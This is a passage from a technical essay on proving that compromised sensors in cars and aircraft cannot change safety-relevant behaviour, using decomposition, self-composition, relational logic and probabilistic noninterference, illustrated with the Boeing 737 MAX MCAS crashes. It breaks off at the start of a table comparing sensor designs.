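Without its condition about reading, the sequence rule would let us prove false claims. Suppose A is `vₛ := vₚ`, a working speed sensor, and B is `vₛ := *`, a compromised one. Let H contain only the physical speed vₚ and the acceleration a. Neither program changes these, so A ≈ B on H.

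The same controller C now follows each sensor. It brakes if vₛ is above 10 m/s and accelerates otherwise. At a true speed of 20 m/s, the car with the working sensor always brakes, but the other car accelerates if its sensor reports 5 m/s. The two sequences are therefore not equivalent on H, even though their parts are. The condition rules this case out because C reads vₛ, so H would have to contain vₛ, and A and B do not agree on vₛ.

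The loop rule has the same condition because each cycle may read values left by the previous one. If a controller stores a reading in one cycle and acts on it in the next, a false reading does not affect the car's motion until the second cycle.

### Three speed sensors and a vote

The car with three speed sensors begins each cycle with this program:

`vₛ₁ := vₚ ; vₛ₂ := vₚ ; vₛ₃ := vₚ ;`
`if (vₛ₁ = vₛ₂ or vₛ₁ = vₛ₃) then vₛ := vₛ₁ else vₛ := vₛ₂`

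If sensor 1 agrees with either of the others, the controller uses its reading. Otherwise sensor 1 must be the false one, assuming that at most one sensor is, so the controller uses sensor 2. With a true speed of 20 m/s, the vote gives these results:

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Speed the controller uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
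| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

The last row shows what happens if an attacker controls two sensors and makes them agree.

To prove that one compromised sensor is harmless, let V be the vote with working sensors, V′ the vote with sensor 1 compromised, and C the rest of the cycle, including the car's motion. The proof has five steps:

1. Both V and V′ set vₛ to the true speed and leave vₚ alone, so V ≈ V′ on {vₛ, vₚ}.
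2. C also reads the distance dₚ and the constants A, B and ε. The vote mentions none of these, so the longer-list rule adds them. V and V′ are now equivalent on everything that C reads.
3. C ≈ C on the same list, so the sequence rule gives (V ; C) ≈ (V′ ; C).
4. The list contains everything that a whole cycle reads, so the loop rule extends the result to any number of cycles.
5. The shorter-list rule removes vₛ. The remaining list still contains every variable in the precondition and postcondition, so the car is robustly safe.

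The controller's variable vₛ has to stay on the list until after step 3, because C reads it.

Only the first step involves the attack, and no step involves stopping distances or the equations of motion. We could replace C with a far more complicated car and use the same argument, as long as the new C did not read the three sensors directly.

Similar proofs cover sensors 2 and 3. Each proof assumes that the attacker controls one particular sensor throughout the journey. An attacker who switches between sensors needs a slightly different model, but the remaining steps stay the same because the vote still returns the true speed in every cycle. The vote relies on working sensors agreeing exactly, which real sensors rarely do because they are noisy.

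### Anti-lock brakes

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) keeps a car's wheels turning during hard braking, because a locked wheel slides. The controller in Xiang and colleagues' model calculates the wheel's slip:

λ = (v − ωR)/v

Here v is the car's speed, ω is how fast the wheel rotates and R is the wheel's radius. Slip is 0 when the wheel rolls freely and 1 when it is locked. The safety property is that the wheel keeps turning whenever the car is moving fast.

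Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s on wheels with a radius of 0.3 metres. A freely rolling wheel then turns at 100 radians per second. If a wheel locks while an attacker uses a magnetic field to make its only speed sensor read 100, the controller calculates a slip of 0 and keeps the brake on.

With three wheel-speed sensors and the same vote, the proof for the speed sensors works again with wheel speed in place of car speed. A direct safety proof would be much harder, because the model's formula for tyre friction contains an exponential:

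μ = C₁(1 − e^(−C₂λ)) − C₃λ

The equivalence proof never has to analyse this formula, which belongs to the part that both systems share.

It also fails to detect two mistakes in the published model. The controller brakes when slip is too high and releases the brake when slip is too low, which is the wrong way round. The precondition allows the wheel to start at rest while the car is moving at speed, which already violates the safety property. The uncompromised model is therefore unsafe, and robust safety holds only trivially, as it does for a car with no brakes. Strictly, even the single-sensor version is then robustly safe.

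The two three-sensor systems are still equivalent, and correcting both mistakes would not change that, but someone has to check the controller separately.

### Joining two copies of a program

Decomposition cannot show that the car's speed is independent of a compromised cabin thermometer, even though the speed does not depend on the heating. The equations for the car's motion and its cabin temperature form a single part of the program, and that part reads the heating command. The sequence rule therefore requires H to contain the heating command, but a false thermometer reading changes that command, so the rules cannot complete the proof.

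Self-composition avoids this problem by turning a question about two runs of one program into a question about one run of a longer program, which ordinary proof tools can handle. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) developed it for ordinary programs that handle secrets. To use it against an attacker who controls an input, an analyst makes two copies of the program with separate variables, gives both the same trusted inputs, and lets the untrusted inputs differ. The analyst then places one copy after the other and tries to prove that their trusted outputs are equal.

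Take the program `output := input ; output := 0`, where an attacker controls the input. The joined program is:

`output := input ; output := 0 ; output₁ := input₁ ; output₁ := 0`

Both outputs are 0 whatever the inputs are, so the proof succeeds. If we delete the assignments of 0, inputs of 3 and 7 give outputs of 3 and 7, and the proof fails.

Barthe and colleagues used a program like this to criticise the popular alternative, type systems that label each variable and forbid certain flows between labels. A type system rejects the program because the first assignment copies an untrusted value into a trusted variable, even though the next assignment erases that value. Self-composition is more accurate, but no algorithm can complete every such proof.

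### Two cars in one program

Hybrid programs make this harder because they contain free choices. The braking car may accelerate or brake when the obstacle is far enough away. If two copies of the car start at 20 m/s and choose separately, one may reach 20.2 m/s after a tenth of a second while the other slows to 19.5 m/s. The thermometer did not cause this difference in speed.

Xiang and colleagues therefore move the choice into a variable c, which the program sets at the start of each cycle. The second copy receives the same value. The car accelerates if c is true and brakes if it is false.

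Each cycle can also last any length of time up to the limit ε. If one copy brakes for 0.1 seconds and the other for 0.04, their speeds will again differ, but only because they braked for different times. To prevent this, the two controllers run one after the other, and then the two cars move at the same time, under one combined set of differential equations.

In the thermometer example, each cycle of the joined program contains the following:

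| | Working thermometer | Compromised thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | `c := *` | `c₁ := c` |
| Thermometer | `tempₛ := tempₚ` | `tempₛ₁ := *` |
| Heating | Set `heat` from tempₛ | Set `heat₁` from tempₛ₁ |
| Speed and distance | `vₛ := vₚ ; dₛ := dₚ` | `vₛ₁ := vₚ₁ ; dₛ₁ := dₚ₁` |
| Driving | Set a from c | Set a₁ from c₁ |
| Motion | dₚ′ = −vₚ, vₚ′ = a, tempₚ′ = heat | dₚ₁′ = −vₚ₁, vₚ₁′ = a₁, tempₚ₁′ = heat₁ |

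The claim to prove is that if the cars start with equal speeds and distances, they have equal speeds and distances after every cycle:

`eq → [(both controllers ; both cars move)*] eq`

where eq stands for vₚ = vₚ₁ and dₚ = dₚ₁.

Suppose eq holds at the start of a cycle. Both speed sensors then give the same reading, as do both distance sensors, so the rule for when the car may accelerate gives the same result in both copies. Since c₁ equals c, the two cars also make the same choice, so a = a₁.

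While the cars move, the difference vₚ − vₚ₁ changes at the rate a − a₁, which is 0, so the speeds stay equal. The difference in distance changes at the rate vₚ₁ − vₚ, which is therefore also 0, so the distances stay equal too. Thus eq holds at the end of the cycle and, by induction, after any number of cycles. The cabin temperatures may drift far apart, but no step of the proof depends on them.

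A theorem in the paper connects this result to H-equivalence. The person doing the proof must choose a list of variables for eq that includes everything the protected variables depend on. To protect speed, for example, the list includes distance, because distance affects whether the car may accelerate. The list cannot include any compromised variables. If every cycle preserves equality on the list, the compromised and uncompromised systems are equivalent on the protected variables.

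### When heating and driving share a bus

The electronic units in a modern car often communicate over a shared channel called a bus. Heating and driving messages then use the same wires, which gives a false temperature reading a new way to affect the car's speed.

In Xiang and colleagues' third case study, the bus carries one message per cycle. One variable holds the message's value and another holds its type, either acceleration or heating. The controller first puts the next acceleration command on the bus. A heating message may replace it only if the new acceleration equals the current one.

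Suppose the car is braking at 5 m/s². If the next command is also to brake at 5 m/s², a heating message can take its place, because the car will keep braking at that rate anyway. If the next command is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the values differ, so the driving command must go through. Either way, the car has the acceleration that the driving controller chose. If heating messages had priority, an attacker might use them to keep the bus busy and delay a command to brake.

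To prove this in KeYmaera X, Xiang and colleagues added acceleration to the list of matching variables, because the bus compares the new command with the current one. They proved that the speed, distance and acceleration withstand an attack on the thermometer.

The protection works in only one direction, because a driving command can still reach the heating. When the cabin is exactly at its target temperature, the model leaves the acceleration command on the bus but labels it as a heating message, so the heating receives the number meant for the brakes. This looks like a mistake in the model, but it does not change the result, which concerns only whether the thermometer can affect the driving.

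### What the joined program assumes

This form of self-composition applies only to systems that alternate between a controller step and a period of motion. Both copies must also complete each cycle in the same time. Analyzing an attack that slows the controller by flooding it with data would require a different model.

The controller must also be able to act on every possible false reading. Suppose the heating program contained the bare test `?tempₛ > 0`, which discards any run with a reading of zero or below. In the joined program, the test would discard both copies' runs together. KeYmaera X could then prove that the speeds match without checking those readings.

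Xiang and colleagues describe a simple check for independence, which starts by finding every variable that a compromised sensor might influence. None of these variables may appear in the conditions that limit how long the physical motion lasts, and any test that uses one must be part of a set of alternatives that covers every case. The thermometer program passes because it has separate branches for readings above, below and equal to the target.

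The most important assumption is that the attacker does not influence the shared choices. In a car with a human driver, c stands for the driver's decision to accelerate or brake, and this decision is the same in both copies. This isolates the thermometer's effect on the machinery but leaves out a driver who brakes late because the cabin is unbearably hot.

In a self-driving car, software makes that decision. The model does not describe how, so the proof cannot show that the driving software ignores the thermometer. Xiang and colleagues say that determining whether it does would require a more precise model of the software.

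These gaps matter mainly when tests are the evidence that the uncompromised car is safe. A safety proof that covers every choice the rules permit already covers the late braking and any odd decisions by the software.

### How the effort compares with a safety proof

Proofs about two runs are often harder than proofs about one, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge. The joined thermometer program has eight differential equations, counting the clocks, where the original has four. But nobody has to search for its loop invariant, which is just that the matching variables are equal. For the stopping proof, by contrast, somebody had to find the expression 2Bd − v² and show that the controller always left enough margin.

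This advantage often remains when the physics gets harder. Suppose air resistance slows both cars according to v′ = −v². Let e be the difference between their speeds, v − v₁. Then:

e′ = −(v² − v₁²) = −(v + v₁)e

If e starts at 0, it stays at 0. We do not need a formula for the speed at each moment, or to know whether the car stops in time.

Decomposition is usually even easier, because the proof can omit the physics entirely. Xiang and colleagues suggest combining the methods in large systems. Engineers could use self-composition on the one component that a false reading affects in a complicated way, then use the decomposition rules to extend the result to the rest of the system.

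### Comparing cars at the same place

Sometimes we want to compare two runs at different times. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) compares the speeds at which two cars hit a wall. Both start from rest one metre away, and one accelerates at 1 m/s² and the other at 2 m/s².

The second car is the obvious answer, but the usual argument for it is incomplete because the first car takes longer to reach the wall and so has more time to gain speed. Kolčák and colleagues fix this by comparing the cars at the same place instead of the same time. They mathematically stretch one car's time so that both cars pass every point together, which combines the two motions into one set of equations.

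A computer search then found an invariant that they could not explain intuitively, but there is a simple explanation. A car that starts from rest and accelerates at a over a distance x reaches a speed v with v² = 2ax. When both cars have travelled the same distance, multiplying each car's v² by the other car's acceleration therefore gives the same number. At the wall, the speeds are about 1.41 m/s and 2 m/s.

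They added this method to KeYmaera X and also used it on problems whose exact solutions the tool could not express, such as two objects slowed by different kinds of drag. The method cannot directly express the thermometer example, in which the two cars must share their choices. Xiang and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

Comparisons of this kind can also reduce testing, even when nobody has proved that a car is safe. Suppose a manufacturer sells a car with many possible engine settings, and a proof shows that a more aggressive setting always makes a collision worse. Engineers can then concentrate their tests on the most aggressive setting, as Kolčák and colleagues point out.

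### Newer support in KeYmaera X

When Xiang and colleagues wrote their paper, they had to build the joined programs because KeYmaera X could not compare two programs directly. It now can. Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, gave a set of proof rules for an extended logic that contains the statement α ≤ β. This means that every state program α can reach from a given start is one that program β can also reach from there. The tool's small trusted core now supports this logic. One of its axioms is:

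`α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ)`

If α can reach only states that β can reach, then any condition φ that always holds after β also always holds after α. When β is an uncompromised system and α is the compromised one, this implication has the same conditional form as robust safety. It holds for every φ, so the content of the safety property again makes no difference.

A compromised system usually reaches some new states, if only because the false reading itself is part of the state. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, show how to ignore chosen variables by giving them arbitrary values at the end of both programs. For the three-sensor vote with sensor 1 compromised, the statement would be:

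`(V′ ; vₛ₁ := *) = (V ; vₛ₁ := *)`

This is true because the two votes differ only in what they leave in vₛ₁. Prebet and Platzer developed the method for engineers who want to keep a safety proof after changing a design, but it also looks well suited to sensor attacks.

Their examples suggest that the new method can save a lot of work. One is about ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Researchers had proved it safe using a readable formula that defines which advice is safe, but the aircraft's computer needed a faster formula. The two formulas agree only under certain conditions. Transferring the proof from one to the other took over 200 proof commands by hand and 16 with the new method.

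Another example starts with a car that brakes at the exact moment it reaches its limit. This car is easy to prove safe but unrealistic. Four changes turn it into a car that checks its position only at intervals, and the safety proof carries over. The final rule for when the car may accelerate is the one the braking car has used throughout.

Loops still need care. Prebet and Platzer give the example of adding `?x = 0 ; x := 1` to a program that does not otherwise use x. If x starts at 0, the addition does not affect the rest of the program on the first cycle, but it sets x to 1, so the test fails on the second cycle and discards the run. The loop rule in decomposition and the check for missing cases in self-composition guard against similar mistakes.

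Tools for ordinary programs have also improved, but they fit this problem less well. *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (2025) reports that several logics can now handle claims that a matching run exists, but that they compare programs only at the start and the end, not after every cycle. Self-composition does not need to search for a matching run, because the shared choices determine which run to compare.

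## When do tests of the uncompromised system also cover the compromised one?

Test results carry over to a compromised system if the false readings cannot change anything the testers were judging, including how often it happens. A proof of H-equivalence establishes only part of this, because it shows that the two systems *can* do the same things, according to a model and for the listed variables. Xiang and colleagues do not discuss the other conditions for reusing test results, but most of them follow from the paper's definitions.

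### A single crash makes robust safety trivial

An unsafe system counts as robustly safe against every attack, as the car without brakes did, and a single crash during testing shows that a system is unsafe. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, have been in crashes, so if the requirement is that they never crash, they count as robustly safe even against an attack that makes them crash on every trip.

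A clean record does not solve this problem, because robust safety helps only if failures in the uncompromised system are impossible, not just rare.

The equivalence is therefore the useful result, and it can hold whether or not either system is safe. If it holds for speed and distance, the attack adds no new kind of failure, because any sequence of speeds and distances that leads to a crash under attack could also have occurred with working sensors.

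### Possibility and frequency

It could have occurred, but perhaps only once in a million miles. Suppose the braking car has a tyre-pressure sensor. When the sensor reports a burst tyre, the car brakes. When it reports that the tyres are intact, the driving software may brake or accelerate, as before.

An attacker who falsely reports a burst tyre makes the car brake. But the uncompromised car could also have braked at that moment with sound tyres, because the model lets it brake at any time. If the attacker hides a real burst, the car does what a car with sound tyres could do. So the compromised and uncompromised cars are equivalent with respect to speed and distance.

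Suppose that in tests the car stops abruptly for no reason once every million miles, and that one in 100 of these stops causes a rear-end collision, so there is one collision every 100 million miles. An attacker who triggers a stop every mile would cause one collision every 100 miles, a million times as many, even though the equivalence still holds.

H-equivalence allows this because it requires only that a matching run exist, however improbable. Security researchers call such guarantees *possibilistic*. In an example from O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong's *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, a program reads a secret number and outputs 0 or 1. It outputs 0 with probability 0.99 if the number is even and 0.01 if it is odd. Both outputs are possible either way, so the program passes a possibilistic test. But if even and odd numbers were equally likely to begin with, anyone who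 sees a 0 can be 99% sure that the secret is even.

They therefore define *probabilistic noninterference*, which requires the probability of each public output to be the same whatever the holder of the secret does. To protect integrity instead of secrecy, we can require that

P(r | s) = P(r | s′)

for every record r of the high-integrity variables and any two attacker strategies s and s′. Reporting the true value is one possible strategy, so a failure rate measured with true readings also applies under attack, as long as the record determines what counts as a failure.

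The definition has to cover strategies, not just fixed readings, because attackers can react to what they see. In another example that O'Neill and colleagues take from earlier work, a program tosses a fair coin to pick a bit, shows it to a user, and accepts a bit in return. It outputs 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. If the user always returns 0, whatever the program shows, each output appears half the time. A user who looks at the program's bit before replying can choose the output every time. Tests with a sensor stuck at one value could similarly miss what an attacker can do by watching the car.

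### How shared choices preserve a failure rate

A self-composition proof gives a stronger result than H-equivalence, because both copies of the system receive the same choices. In the tyre example, the proof correctly fails, because when the shared choice is to accelerate, the car with the working sensor accelerates and the other one brakes.

For the cabin thermometer, the proof succeeds. Let c be all the choices made during a journey, including how long each control cycle lasts. Let F(c) be the resulting record of speeds and distances with true readings, and G(c, s) the record with false readings s. The proof shows that

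G(c, s) = F(c) for every c and every s

If the choices have the same probabilities in both cars and the journeys start in the same range of conditions, the two records also have the same probabilities. A dangerous combination of speed and distance that occurs once in a million miles with a working thermometer still occurs once in a million miles with a compromised one. An attacker gains nothing by watching the car, because the equation holds for every s.

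Mathematicians call this way of linking two random processes a *coupling*. *A Separation Logic for Concurrent Randomized Programs* (2018) gives the general rule that if two processes can share their randomness so that their results are always equal, those results have the same distribution. *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (2015) connects couplings to proofs that compare two programs.

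The attacker must not influence the choices. In *Noninterfering Schedulers*, Popescu, Hölzl and Nipkow (2013) prove a related result for programs whose parts take turns running. If the scheduler that assigns the turns is free of interference, their possibilistic guarantee also becomes probabilistic.

Real cars mix random events, such as sensor noise, with events that nobody can assign a probability to, such as a driver's decisions. *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems* (2025) defines noninterference for systems that contain both.

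### Whether the list of variables is complete

Engineers have to judge which variables belong on the list when nobody can state the requirement. In their 737 MAX proof, Xiang and colleagues assume that safety properties "typically" refer to the variables in the model.

False alarms are easy to overlook. Suppose a compromised thermometer triggers a warning that the cabin is overheating, and the driver looks at the dashboard for two seconds before braking. At 20 m/s, the car travels 40 metres in that time, which is its full stopping distance. A proof about speed and distance still succeeds, because the brakes respond to the pedal exactly as before and the proof assumes that the driver makes the same choices in the compromised and uncompromised cars.

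For "the pilot needs no exceptional skill", the list should include alarms and anything else the pilot sees, hears or feels. To check for omissions, engineers can use program analysis to find every variable in the model that the compromised sensor might influence, then ask test pilots which of those would affect their opinion. Neither step requires a definition of skill, but the analysis cannot find an alarm that the model leaves out.

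### Sensors that fail together

The car with three speed sensors tolerates one false reading but not two that agree. Suppose each sensor fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two sensors fail on the same trip about three times in a million. If all three share a power supply that fails on one trip in 10,000, they fail together more than 30 times as often. An attacker who can reach one sensor may be able to reach the others in the same way, so the proof needs to cover every group that could plausibly fail together.

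Rushby's example of two computers that check each other shows how easy it is to miss such a group. Rushby points out that the computers need separate power supplies, since a wrong voltage could cause the same error in both. The automated tool that searched for undetected failures could not find this problem because the model did not include power supplies.

The equivalence that Xiang and colleagues claim for their 737 MAX model depends on an assumption about joint sensor failures. The aircraft has two sensors that measure its angle to the oncoming air, and the corrected controller compares them. The model already allows either sensor to be wrong in any cycle. If we add an attack on the left sensor exactly as their definition prescribes, both sensors can be wrong and still agree, and the equivalence fails. It holds if at most one sensor is wrong at a time, which is presumably what they meant.

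### Fallback modes

A system that detects a false reading may switch to a fallback mode, such as one that ignores the sensor or hands control to a person. An attacker can then keep the system in a mode that testers rarely saw.

Suppose the car's sensors disagree on one trip in 10,000, triggering its fallback mode, and testers complete 30,000 trips without a failure. With 95% confidence, this rules out an overall failure rate above one in 10,000 trips. But the car used its fallback mode on only about three of those trips. Three successes rule out only fallback failure rates above 63%, and an attacker can force the fallback on every trip.

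The equivalence proof does not reveal this problem if the uncompromised model can also enter the fallback mode, as the 737 MAX model can. Testers have to trigger the fallback deliberately. About 3,000 deliberate switches to the fallback without a failure would rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. Testers should also trigger it at awkward moments, because the switch itself may be the dangerous part.

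### Whether the model matches what engineers built

A model usually leaves some choices open, and the finished system has to settle them. O'Neill and colleagues call it a *refinement attack* when the way a choice is settled breaks a guarantee. Suppose a model allows a program to read a secret bit and then output either 0 or 1. A program that outputs the result of a coin toss and one that outputs the secret bit both fit the model, but the second reveals the secret. Similarly, driving software that brakes whenever the cabin is hot fits a model in which the car may brake at any time.

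The driving software can depend on the cabin temperature in less obvious ways. If the heating and driving software take numbers from the same random list, and the heating software takes one only when the cabin is hot, a false temperature reading changes which number the driving software gets next. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this by giving trusted and untrusted choices separate lists.

Timing can have the same effect. In *Probabilistic Noninterference in a Concurrent Language*, Volpano and Smith describe two routines that write different values to the same variable, so the later write determines its final value. A secret determines how long one routine takes. If the scheduler can run the routines in any order, either can finish last, but if the scheduler chooses between them at random at each step, the secret usually determines the final value. Smith and Volpano show that giving the routines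 turns of fixed length is no safer.

The best evidence on how verified software fails in practice comes from Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs, and Fonseca and colleagues still found 16 bugs:

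| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and other servers | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

One server treated each network read as a complete request, so it crashed when only part of a request had arrived. Another applied duplicate messages twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one. Two bugs in the verification tools could cause the tools to accept incorrect programs.

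Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of searching, although unverified systems of this kind have many. The proofs seem to have worked very well for what they covered. The bugs the researchers did find were mostly in the few hundred lines that connected verified code to everything else.

The study covers only three research prototypes, so its proportions may not hold for cars or aircraft. But sensor proofs have a similar boundary. In the model, a compromised thermometer can report any real number, but an actual one can also send half a message, the same message twice or something that is not a number. If such a message crashes a computer that also controls the brakes, the thermometer affects the driving in a way the model does not allow.

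Engineers can test this boundary with little effort by sending malformed messages. After finding the 16 bugs, Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that detect 13 of them. The tools would probably catch a smaller share of bugs that their designers didn't already know about.

### What the alternatives cost and cover

Engineers who cannot meet these conditions could try to prove directly that the compromised system is safe. A direct proof covers every false reading and needs no test results about the uncompromised system, but it takes a lot of work. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, reports that the seL4 kernel had about 10,000 lines of code and needed about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof, which took 25 to 30 person-years. AI is reducing the work, but a direct proof is still not possible for a property such as "the car recognises pedestrians".

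Testing under attack requires no formula, list of variables or model. Testers feed the car false readings and see what happens, which could reveal a distracting alarm or a crashed computer that a proof had missed. But they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks. If a speed sensor reports one of 256 values ten times a second, an attacker has about 10¹⁴⁴⁵ possible sequences for a single minute. Testers learn little about the worst of these from random sampling, and each attack they choose needs its own trial. To show that failures happen less than once in a million miles under each of ten attacks, they would have to drive 30 million miles in total without a failure.

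The third alternative is a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each action and blocks unsafe ones. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, carefully checked controller takes over from a complex one while the simple one can still keep the system safe. The Boeing 777, for example, has a secondary controller based on the older 747. With this design, engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the switch, but the monitor protects only the property it enforces.

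Chow and colleagues argue that a monitor for a self-driving car should be simple enough to verify, should intervene only when necessary, and should prevent accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They think a conventional monitor cannot do all three, because it would need sophisticated perception of its own. A simple lidar monitor that brakes when it detects a few nearby points will brake for snowflakes, and one that waits for many points may miss a motorcycle.

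Their solution requires the main software to select lidar points showing that the lane ahead is clear. The monitor then checks that the points cover the lane densely enough and that the sensor has signed them. Chow and colleagues tried this on a tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor let the car drive through the confetti, and blocked it when the main software had wrongly discarded the points on a cable. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller 2,231.

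The check was fairly coarse. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, it could rule out only obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide, which includes cars but not motorcycles. It also could not tell a paper bag from a rock.

This design still depends on the sensors being accurate. A signature shows which sensor produced a reading, but a lidar that an attacker has fooled with a laser will sign false points too. A monitor therefore helps against a compromised sensor only if its own sensors are still accurate. An independence proof could show that the monitor does not rely on the compromised sensor, and should be fairly easy for a program of 82 lines.

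Often engineers do not have to abandon the original tests when a condition fails, because they can repair the design or add tests for what the attack changes:

| Condition | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| The two systems are equivalent, and not just robustly safe | Find the readings that break the equivalence, then change the design or test with those readings |
| The attack cannot change how often a behaviour occurs | Trigger the behaviour deliberately and measure how often it causes harm |
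| The list contains everything the requirement depends on | Add what is missing and repeat the proof, or test with the false alarm sounding |
| The proof covers every group of sensors that can fail together | Prove the result for the whole group, or give the sensors separate power, wiring and designs |
| Testers have covered the fallback mode | Test it as a separate system, including the switch into it |
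| The model matches the finished system | Correct the model and repeat the proof, then test the boundary with malformed messages |

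## What does the Boeing 737 MAX case show?

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart after the software on each acted on false readings from a single sensor. An attempt to prove that such readings were harmless would have failed quickly, and it would not have required equations of flight or a definition of safety. But no such proof could have shown whether the aircraft was safe with the software switched off, or whether pilots could cope with the other false warnings the sensor caused, and answering those questions required flight tests and pilots.

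Xiang and colleagues' published proof about the aircraft has a gap, and repairing it shows which question testers still have to answer.

### What MCAS was for

An aircraft's angle of attack is, roughly, the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. American rules set a minimum for the force a pilot needs to pull on the control column near a stall and in tight turns. One of these rules, section 25.143, also contains the requirement about exceptional piloting skill.

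The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review after the crashes (FAA, 2020), the new engines make the control column lighter to pull near a stall and in tight turns than the rules allow.

Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot then had to pull harder to keep the nose up. MCAS could activate only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Airliners rarely fly at such high angles of attack, so it should hardly ever have activated.

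Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further, by up to 2.5 degrees.

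### How one sensor caused repeated activations

The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its fuselage, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. The pilots could move it back with electric switches on the control wheel, but with the flaps up the switches moved it at only 0.2 degrees per second, so undoing a full command took 12.5 seconds.

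Using the switches also reset MCAS. If the sensor still reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Each command moved the stabiliser by the same amount from its current position. If MCAS moved it by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moved it back by only 1 degree, it would be 4.5 degrees out of position after three rounds.

Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, pulling the column all the way back cannot hold the nose up.

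On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the plane's replacement sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX.

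### What the crews faced

The false angle also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, because the aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to calculate both. The crews faced these problems while the aircraft kept pushing its nose down.

The aircraft had an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge. The flight crew manual did not explain MCAS, because the explanation was removed from the draft during certification.

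The FAA lists excessive workload among the causes of both accidents. It considers the repeated nose-down commands by far the largest contributor and the only effect of the faulty sensor that prevented a safe landing.

Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS and assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only a little over one degree. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the official guidance behind the four-second figure. The guidance was meant for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

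On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had faced the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. After the first crash, the FAA concluded from the flight data that an average crew with no warning could handle the failure using existing procedures. It still ordered a revised procedure as an interim measure, but the second aircraft crashed four months later. One successful flight was very weak evidence, because a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

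### Why certification missed the danger

When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, certification concentrates on the changes and whatever they affect. MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack sensors, which Boeing had kept from the 737 NG, so under this approach nobody had a reason to re-examine them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommends that regulators also examine whatever can affect the changes. Proving independence starts with the same examination, because it requires tracing how a false reading could reach the controls.

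The panel also found that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS over several documents. The regulator's technical staff would not have learned from these which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

Boeing's probability calculation was questionable too. The probability of one type of MCAS failure could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet this target, Boeing multiplied the failure's probability by one in 1,000 because the aircraft rarely flies in certain conditions. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would then have been acceptable.

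The panel thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. Such a discount is justified only if the failure is not dangerous outside those conditions, but a sensor that always reads too high can trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

### A proof without flight dynamics

Xiang and colleagues model only how the aircraft chooses the angle that it passes to MCAS. Let `angleₚ` be the true angle, `left` and `right` the two sensor readings, and `angleₛ` the angle that MCAS receives. Each control cycle begins with:

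`((left := angleₚ ; right := *) ∪ (left := * ; right := angleₚ)) ;`
`(angleₛ := left ∪ angleₛ := right)`

In the first line, one sensor is correct and the other can show any number. The second line selects one of the two sensors. Everything else in the model is named but not defined, including MCAS, the aircraft's motion, the precondition and the safety property.

Boeing proposed comparing the two sensors. Xiang and colleagues model this by adding a step:

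`if left = right then leave angleₛ alone, else angleₛ := 0`

An angle of 0 stands for MCAS doing nothing.

The proof then follows the one for three speed sensors. Its first step is the claim that an attack on one sensor makes no difference to `angleₛ` or `angleₚ`. The sequence and loop rules extend this claim to a whole flight. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the original design is not robustly safe and that the corrected one is.

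### Where the proof fails

We can check the first claim by listing the angles that MCAS could receive. Suppose the true angle is 3 degrees:

| Sensors | Original design | Corrected design |
|---|---|---|
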